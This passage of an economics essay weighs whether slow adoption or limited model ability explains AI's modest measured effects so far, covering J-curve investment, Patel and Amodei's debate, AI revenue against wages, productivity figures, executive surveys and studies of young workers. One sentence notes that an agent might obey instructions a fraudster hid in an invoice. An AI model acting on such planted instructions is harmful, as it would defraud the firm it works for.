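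The most useful test would compare firms over time, with a deadline set in advance. Researchers could match firms that reorganised around AI in 2024 with similar firms that did not, and check which were ahead in 2030. They would have to include firms that closed and projects that managers abandoned. Six years seems a reasonable deadline, because the surviving manufacturers were growing faster within four years of 2017. If the early reorganisers had no lead by then, defenders of the J-curve would have to explain why AI needs longer than older, less flexible software did.

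Even a clear lead would not settle whether the models of 2024 were good enough, because the firms would have switched to better ones in the meantime.

### When models change before the investment pays off

Hidden capital loses value over time, as machines do. In the J-curve model, the stock of each type of capital changes each year by

*I − δK*

where *I* is new investment, *K* is the existing stock and *δ* is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete. The model treats *δ* as fixed, but for AI it probably depends on how often developers release new models. Instructions that work around one model's mistakes may be useless with the next. Clean data, written procedures, access rights and automatic tests should mostly remain useful.

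The firm in the example spends 10 to gain 4 a year for three years. If a new model makes its procedures worthless after one year, the firm loses 6, or 2 if this happens after two years. This risk is serious when a project's benefits arrive slowly. Barr assumes that the costs of an AI project fall in the first 12 to 18 months and that the benefits build up over 24 to 42 months. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, a figure Barr also uses, it will have grown 16-fold after 28 months. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but they would give a manager who believed them reason to hesitate before designing a department around today's models.

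Whether a firm gains by waiting for the next model depends mostly on how much of its redesign work will carry over to that model. Suppose a redesign takes a year, costs 10, and then brings in 4 a year with today's model or 6 a year with a better model that comes out next year. The table shows the firm's net gain over five years.

| What happens next year | Redesign now | Wait a year, then redesign |
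|---|---|---|
| No better model ever appears | 6 | 2 |
| A better model appears, but the old redesign doesn't work with it | 6 | 8 |
| A better model appears, and the old redesign works with it | 14 | 8 |

A firm that expects the middle outcome should wait, but it would have no reason to wait if progress halted. A firm that expects its redesign to carry over should start now, though a halt would cut its gain from 14 to 6. If the redesign cost 20 instead of 10, a halt would turn the firm's gain of 4 into a loss of 4. Some firms are presumably preparing for models that don't exist yet, and might stop if they learned those models would never come.

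If AI progress halted, each redesign would also last longer. A project that costs 10 and brings in 2 a year loses money if it lasts three years but brings in 20 if it lasts ten. Many small improvements that aren't worth making today would then be worthwhile, which supports Mowshowitz's view that people would put more effort into customising models that stayed the same.

A halt would probably speed up adoption where existing models can already do the work and slow it down where they can't. It is hard to know how many firms are in each group. In the 2021 factory survey, 43 percent of managers named cost as an obstacle to using AI, and 28 percent had difficulty finding a use for it. Cost would probably keep falling after a halt, because chips would still improve. But a halt wouldn't itself create uses for AI in factories that had none.

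If many firms started to reorganise soon after a halt, measured productivity would at first grow more slowly, because more people would be working on redesign and fewer on output that statisticians count. For the first few years, the figures could look like proof that the models had never been good enough.

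## Whether AI labour should spread faster than earlier technologies

Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Factory owners, for example, had to rearrange their buildings to get much out of electric motors. A firm can hire an accountant without reorganising its office. She finds her way around the files, asks colleagues when she is stuck and is usually doing useful work within weeks. If an AI agent is more like the accountant than the motor, the pace of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how fast it should spread.

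Patel made this comparison in December 2025, in reply to people who blame slow diffusion for the limited use of AI outside coding. He called their explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He thinks the models lack the abilities that would make them widely valuable, and that firms would very quickly adopt models that had them.

### Hiring a person and adopting a model

Firms hire people constantly, even though hiring is slow and risky. Patel thinks an AI as able as a person would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also what economists call a lemons market, because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones. With AI, an employer could test a model once and then run as many copies as it wanted. Firms haven't taken on AI workers on anything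 like that scale, so Patel concludes that current models are far less able than people.

Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and adds that AGI will be able to do the same things. In the discussion of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes compares the arrival of AGI to population growth. When more people are born or immigrate, both demand and production rise for nearly everything, and he expects the same if the newcomers are AGIs. One critic answered that economists differ from Byrnes mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do. Byrnes said he did not object to economists who accept that real AGI would have extreme effects but don't expect it soon. Patel is therefore using a comparison about future AGI to judge current models.

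Used that way, the hiring comparison shows only that current models can't simply replace employees, and many people who blame slow diffusion would agree. A model that can do half the tasks in a job is useful only once someone has arranged for other people to do the rest, which takes the kind of reorganisation that slowed the spread of electricity. The comparison therefore counts strongly against the claim that today's models are already as good as office workers, but only weakly against Mollick, who allows five to ten years for the effects to appear.

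The advantages Patel lists are also smaller for current models than for the AGI he has in mind. An agent reads quickly, but it can use only written information that fits in its context window. Copies can share notes, but a bank wouldn't want its agent's notes to reach the copies working for a rival. Each firm also has to test a model on the firm's own work and repeat the test when a new version comes out.

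Copies of a model also share its mistakes. If one clerk in a hundred misreads a discount clause, about 1 percent of the invoices with that clause go wrong. If a hundred copies of a model misread it, all the invoices with that clause go wrong. But one corrected instruction may fix all hundred copies, while a manager might have to explain the clause to each new clerk.

### What an employee has that an agent lacks

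Even a very able agent would start without several things that employers take for granted in a person.

| What the employer relies on | A new employee | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Can sign contracts and hold a professional licence | Needs a person or company to sign for it |
| Accountability | Can lose a job or a licence, or go to prison | Has no job or licence to lose, so others must answer for it |
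| Trusted identity | Has papers, references and a face that colleagues know | Works through an account that somebody set up for it |
| Access rights | Gets the usual permissions for the job | Gets permissions that somebody has to work out |

Such an obstacle is probably due to institutions rather than the agent's ability if it would remain even with an agent as dependable as a good employee.

AI agents would lack legal standing until lawmakers changed the rules. Skilled immigrants face a version of this problem, so Byrnes's "immediately" is too strong. They may wait years for a visa, and an experienced surgeon often has to repeat part of her training before she can operate in a new country. But most office jobs don't require a licence, so an agent can prepare a contract and a manager can sign it. The manager has to spend time reading it first, and how closely she needs to read depends on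 how often the agent gets contracts wrong.

Accountability is less of an obstacle to adopting AI agents than it might seem. When a clerk pays the wrong supplier, the firm usually bears the loss, as it would if an agent had made the mistake. The threat of dismissal makes the clerk careful, but an agent that was already careful wouldn't need it. The exceptions are jobs such as auditing or medicine, where the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

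Giving agents access to a firm's systems is difficult partly because they are unreliable. A firm can let a new accountant into the payroll system because it can roughly predict what she will do there. It can't predict an agent as well, and the agent might follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. If a manager forbids agents to send anything after a near miss like Ho's with the newsletter, the reason for the rule is that the agents aren't reliable enough. But setting up accounts and permissions would take some work even for a perfect agent.

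Start-ups can avoid many of these obstacles. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that if a big bank or drug company didn't want to use AI geniuses, the geniuses could start their own company. The law would still require a human owner, but one person can own a company in which AI agents do nearly all the work.

If current models could do most office jobs, founders could use them to undercut firms that pay people to do those jobs. The start-up Every has kept hiring people despite its use of AI agents. That is only one company, and a new firm still has to win customers and permits. But slow approval inside large companies can't explain why start-ups still hire office staff.

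### Amodei's two exponentials

Patel put the charge of "cope" to Amodei in February 2026. Amodei answered that the delay from diffusion is real and is not caused only by the models' limits. He said the models' ability and their spread through the economy are both growing exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor each year, with the spread following the ability. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

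His example was Claude Code, which is easy to install but which large companies adopt later than start-ups. At a large food company, the lawyers have to approve it, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. The company's leaders must decide that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, then explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan how 3,000 developers will get access. Some companies were so keen that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

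Amodei and Patel agreed that the models of early 2026 fell short of AGI. When Patel described people who say we would basically have AGI if it weren't for slow diffusion, Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He said that if a data centre held the equivalent of a country of geniuses, everyone in Washington would know it. He and Patel disagreed about how long firms would take to adopt better models.

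Amodei's spending plans fit his view. He thought a "country of geniuses" might exist within one or two years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one to five years, though he doubted it would take five. He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and its revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of computing to run an actual country of geniuses.

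The delays Amodei describes last months or perhaps a couple of years, so they can't explain low use for long. They also don't explain why use differs between coding and other office work. A company that buys Claude Enterprise has presumably taken Claude through its legal and security checks, yet these companies spend very little on users who don't code. Approval of the purchase therefore can't be what is holding those users back, though some may still lack access to the right data, and good products for their work may not exist yet.

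Organisations can approve AI budgets quickly. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. But $100,000 would pay for little more than one clerk at the $80,000 assumed earlier. About 250 customers had reached $10 million, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). That amount would pay for 125 clerks, a tiny part of a large bank's payroll.

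### AI revenue compared with wages

Patel wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times smaller. He took this as evidence that AI models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

Knowledge workers' wages were about 1,000 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, a tenth of the gap Patel described. The two companies started 2026 with revenue of about $30 billion a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Wages 10,000 times as large would be $300 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. Patel's figure comes close only if Anthropic's revenue alone, $9 billion, is compared with all human wages, which he put at about $50 trillion when he spoke to Amodei.

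The table uses $20 trillion as a low figure for knowledge workers' wages and the $50 trillion for all workers as a high one.

| Annualised AI revenue | $20 trillion in wages is larger by | $50 trillion in wages is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, start of 2026: $30 billion | 670 times | 1,700 times |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, October–November 2026: $131 billion | 150 times | 380 times |
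| All generative AI, August 2026: nearly $200 billion | 100 times | 250 times |

The $131 billion is the sum of $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October and about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November, the latter reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Both are run rates, which extend recent sales over a full year. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, so one strong month can raise the figure a lot. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is only $68 billion. The companies also count sales through cloud providers differently, as You and Bye point out. Anthropic books the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI books only its own share.

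AI revenue is still two orders of magnitude below wages, but it would be much lower than wages even if AI replaced every office worker, because firms buy AI because it costs less than staff. In the earlier cost example, the agent cost a fifth as much as the clerk. At that ratio, $131 billion in AI revenue would buy work that costs about $655 billion in wages, which is 1.3 percent of the higher wage figure and 3.3 percent of the lower one. These percentages overstate AI's share of the work, because much of the revenue comes from private use or from helping people who still do most of the task. The revenue of late 2026 is far too small for AI to be doing most office work, but it doesn't show how much AI could do.

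### What prices leave out

Revenue measures what customers pay, and competition can push the price far below what the product is worth to them. Suppose reviewing a contract with AI saves a firm $100, and several companies can supply the review at a cost of $5. The price will fall to about $5, and the firm or its clients will keep most of the other $95. If the price then halves and firms review 50 percent more contracts, revenue falls by a quarter even though AI is doing more work.

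Something like this is already happening on a small scale. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47 if usage had stayed the same. Customers would probably have used Claude less at the old prices, so the true effect was smaller.

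On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei compared AI to cloud computing, where three or four large companies earn moderate profits. He expects AI products to remain more differentiated than cloud services, which would protect AI companies' prices. Patel thought an AI company could charge well above cost only while its model was better than the alternatives. If he is right, revenue would become a worse guide to usefulness if progress halted, because competitors could still catch up with today's best models and prices would fall. AI companies might then earn less while their customers got more work out of the same models.

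Revenue can also overstate usefulness. A failed $1 million trial adds as much to an AI company's sales as a $1 million system that works. Customers tend to stop paying for failures eventually, so lasting sales are better evidence of usefulness than a sudden jump.

### What the growth suggests

Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming more useful slowly, "at the rate the long timelines people predict". He expected them to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. The industry's revenue was already close to the bottom of that range by August 2026. His forecast about automation may still be right, but judging by revenue, models have become useful much faster than he expected.

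Epoch AI found that once each company had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. Because Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI, You and Bye prefer to use the two companies' combined revenue, which roughly tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. Very few technology companies with sales above $1 billion double them in a year.

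Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, and Ehsan reports that the company warned in its filing of a further, possibly sharp, slowdown. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6-fold in a year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but its run rate then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a much better model doesn't guarantee steady sales growth in the following months.

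You and Bye ask whether revenue growth comes from better models or from the spread of existing ones. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the company's revenue rose more than tenfold to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have set off a similar burst when they became good enough around the end of 2025. This pattern gives some support to both Patel and Amodei, since new abilities seem to start each burst and customers then take a year or more to respond fully.

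If progress halted, the current burst would presumably end eventually, and no new one would follow. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while. They also expect that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving then. At the price ratio in the clerk example, $1 trillion would buy work worth $5 trillion, or a tenth of all human wages. But that industry would rely on models from 2027, and people would still do most of the world's paid work.

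## What productivity, employment and company data show so far

The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue doesn't show whether their customers produce more. The best place to look for extra output is the United States, where AI spending is very high and the government publishes productivity figures every quarter.

### A strong quarter in an average year

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. According to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output grew by 3.7 percent and hours worked by only 0.1 percent. An annual rate shows how much growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so productivity actually rose by about 0.9 percent over the three months.

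Productivity rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, matching the average since 1947 reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was faster than the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but slightly below the 2.2 percent average since the end of 2019. It was also slower than in 2024, when productivity grew by 3.0 percent even though AI models were far weaker and fewer people used them.

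One quarter of strong productivity growth is little evidence of an effect from AI, because the figures vary widely from quarter to quarter. Growth fell from 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.8 percent two quarters later, even though AI had not got worse. The bureau also revises its estimates substantially as better data arrive. It first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, as CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* reported, and later cut this to 1.6 percent.

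| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The latest productivity figure will probably change too. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent after that figure came out. If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, and the estimate of hours worked stayed the same, productivity growth would be about 4.8 percent for the quarter and 2.4 percent for the year.

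These statistics could easily miss the effect that AI should have had by now. Korinek and colleagues assume that people used AI for 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026 and saved roughly 26 to 36 percent of the time on it. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.5 percent, built up over several years. The revision to the fourth quarter of 2025 alone lowered the measured level of productivity by about 0.3 percent. The figures are good enough to rule out that AI was already doing a large share of American work, but not precise enough to distinguish a small effect from none.

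### What the data centres add

AI investment also raises output, regardless of how useful AI is at work. A data centre counts towards GDP as it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6 percent.

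Much of this money goes abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that pays for imported chips, American GDP rises by only $40 million, because statisticians subtract imports. The economist James Hamilton made this point about the first estimate of third-quarter GDP in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). He attributed most of the improvement over the previous quarter to goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

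In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) tried to calculate AI investment's net contribution to growth. They added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and adjusted for trade in computer equipment. These categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but the net effect varied a lot because imports offset much of the spending in some quarters. The categories also include ordinary office computers and software that have little to do with AI.

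Building data centres adds to hours worked as well as to output, so it raises output per hour only if builders produce more per hour than the average worker. A finished data centre needs a lot of capital but very few staff, so it can raise labour productivity much more than total factor productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in May that labour productivity had made solid gains in recent years, while total factor productivity had grown little since a surge after the pandemic. Either heavy investment or the early part of a J-curve would produce this pattern.

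Spending on data centres also depends partly on the models that companies hope to build next. It would probably fall if companies learned that no better models were coming, even if customers kept finding new uses for existing ones.

### Small effects or the start of a boom

Carollo and colleagues, staff economists at the Federal Reserve who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, judge that the use of AI has so far had small effects on aggregate productivity and small, somewhat mixed effects on the labour market. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate generative AI, and they say most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on prices is easier to see, because demand from data centres has made memory chips and other equipment expensive enough to raise overall inflation.

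The four expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the changes to the labour market are still to come.

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but several of those years came before people used AI widely at work, which suggests that AI doesn't explain all of the increase. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* suggests that firms short of workers invested in other labour-saving technology.

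Comparisons between industries also suggest that AI explains little of the recent pickup in productivity growth. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026), Çakır Melek and Miller of the Kansas City Fed found that a few industries accounted for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI tended to have faster growth, but this explained little of the overall pickup. Soto and colleagues found that productivity had also grown faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, such as finance and information. However, these trends had been fairly steady for years, and if AI were the cause, the gap in growth between these sectors and the rest should have widened recently.

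Measurement problems could hide some gains. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to halve its price for a standard contract and writes the same number of contracts, its output will appear to fall by half unless the price index records the cut.

Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve model, thinks the gains have already arrived. In February 2026, he wrote in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. According to Fortune (2026), he based this on two figures. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP appeared to be growing at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. More output with hardly any more workers means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson concluded that the United States was leaving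 the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase".

Later data weakened this argument. GDP grew at a rate of only 0.2 percent in that quarter, and the bureau now puts productivity growth for 2025 as a whole at 2.1 percent. Brynjolfsson's argument has more support if one compares the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024, since productivity in the business sector, including farms, rose by 2.5 percent between them. But that is only slightly above the average since 2019, so there is little extra growth to attribute to AI.

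The low number of new jobs isn't clear evidence that AI is reducing hiring either. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed out in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the labour force had hardly grown over the year, so employers had few additional people to hire.

The Decoder notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. He also has a bet on productivity growth. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, he wins if it averages 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent so far, so he needs only about 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade. He will probably win, but partly because of growth in the years before ChatGPT.

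### What executives report

Surveys of firms can detect effects that are too small to see in national statistics. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports the results of one such survey. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at three central banks and an Australian university asked the same questions of nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms surveyed, 69 percent used AI.

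More than 80 percent of the firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

Those forecasts are small compared with AI companies' predictions, though executives who barely use a technology may forecast its effects poorly. The executives also presumably expected AI to keep improving, so they would have forecast even smaller effects if they had thought progress was about to stop.

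American executives were more positive in another survey. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives reported productivity gains, which seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

A column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, shows how researchers can check such reports. Firms state how much AI has raised their productivity and, separately, how much it has changed their revenue and employment. If a manager says that AI made staff 4 percent more productive but raised revenue by 1 percent and left headcount unchanged, the implied gain is only 1 percent. The column attributes the difference to delayed output and to quality improvements that don't yet show up in revenue. That may be right, but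 the managers could also be mistaken, like the programmers in METR's first trial, who perceived a gain but had none.

### Danish pay and hours

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to the country's unusually good records of earnings and working hours. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations that seemed especially suited to chatbots, including accounting, customer support, software development and teaching.

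Humlum and Vestergaard compared how workers' pay and hours changed after ChatGPT came out at employers that encouraged chatbot use and at employers that did not. They found no significant effect in any occupation they studied, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, or roughly an hour in a Danish working week. Little of this saving translated into higher pay. Chatbots also created some new work, such as checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

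The study is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 didn't change Danish working life much. It can't show whether firms produced more, since staff may have used the hour they saved to do better work for the same pay. The effects of chatbots that answered questions are also a poor guide to the effects of the agents of late 2026.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among workers early in their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones. A relative fall can occur without many people losing their jobs. For example, if employment grew by 10 percent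 in the least exposed occupations and shrank by 4 percent in the most exposed ones, the relative fall would be about 13 percent.

Older workers in the same occupations did not see such a decline. The losses among young workers were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

The main objection is that ChatGPT appeared in the same year that interest rates rose sharply, after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly answered this by comparing occupations within the same firm, since higher interest rates should affect the whole firm. But a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior receptionists, and this comparison would not correct for that.

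Later studies with other data gave a mixed picture:

- Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum (2025) studied 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. Firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI then employed fewer junior staff than other firms did. Soto and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the effect comes from slower hiring rather than layoffs.
- The Budget Lab at Yale (2025) looked at the mix of occupations across the whole workforce and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release.
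- Anthropic, in its March 2026 comparison of theoretical and observed AI use, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. It did find signs that young people were getting fewer new jobs in exposed occupations, but this result was barely statistically significant.

These findings are compatible, because young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. If firms hired fewer of them, the overall mix of occupations would hardly change. Someone who couldn't find a first job as a programmer might also take another job or stay at university, and so wouldn't count as an unemployed programmer. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. That seems the most reasonable reading, though the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

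The wider labour market shows no sign of mass replacement. In September 2026 American employers had about 7.5 million job openings, and the number of layoffs had hardly changed. Labour's share of business output has fallen to about 53 percent, around its lowest since records began in 1947. Replacing workers with machines could lower that share, but it also falls when prices rise faster than pay, whether or not anyone uses AI. In the second quarter, the prices of what nonfarm businesses produced rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent, while hourly pay rose by only 2.7 percent.

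### What the data can decide

Most of these results fit both explanations for AI's limited effect. Firms that use AI lightly will get little out of it, whether they have overlooked a very capable model or have sensibly concluded that it can't do most of their work. The two explanations make different predictions about firms that have integrated AI deeply:

| What researchers could observe | If deployment is the limit | If ability is the limit |
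|---|---|---|
| A firm that keeps the same model for years | Its gains continue to grow as it reorganises | Its gains level off once it has automated what the model can do |
| Deep and light users of the same model | Deep users pull far ahead | Deep users lead by a modest amount |
| The months after a better model comes out | Little changes until firms reorganise further | Gains jump, most of all at firms that were already well organised |
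| Work that is left to people | It differs from firm to firm, depending on what each has reorganised | It is much the same at all the deep users |

Both limits can apply at once. A firm might double its gains by reorganising and then see them level off, so what matters is how large they are by then.

The best evidence comes from software, where many firms have integrated AI deeply. Gains there largely tracked the release of better models, which suggests that model ability limited them more than incomplete integration did. It is much harder to tell whether this holds for other office work, where few firms have integrated AI far enough for gains to level off.

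The Danish study offers a small test outside software. Employers who encouraged chatbot use had access to the same models as those who didn't, and many also provided training, yet their staff's pay and hours did not rise relative to those of other workers. This is slight evidence against the view that deployment was the main limit in 2024. But encouraging chatbot use is a much smaller change than redesigning a department, and higher output might not have shown up in pay.

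Chatterji and colleagues found that existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers increased their use over time. Firms may have been learning to get more out of AI, as the deployment explanation predicts, but OpenAI also improved its models over the same period, which could also have contributed. OpenAI's records measure how much text the models produced, not whether it was useful.

The same records could support a better test because they include the date each firm adopted the product. Suppose one firm bought it in early 2024 and another in the autumn of 2025. In March 2026 both have the same models, so a lead for the first firm would suggest experience matters. Comparing each firm six months after it adopted the product would hold experience constant while the models differ. Both comparisons are imperfect because early adopters tend to be larger and spend more on research, and late adopters can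 copy what others have learned. Researchers would also need to measure what the firms produced.

Firms that keep the same model for years would provide even better evidence. A hospital might have to repeat a long approval process to replace its model, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it unchanged for as long as it likes. If such organisations were still finding large new savings after three years with the same model, that would strongly suggest that deployment had been limiting the gains.
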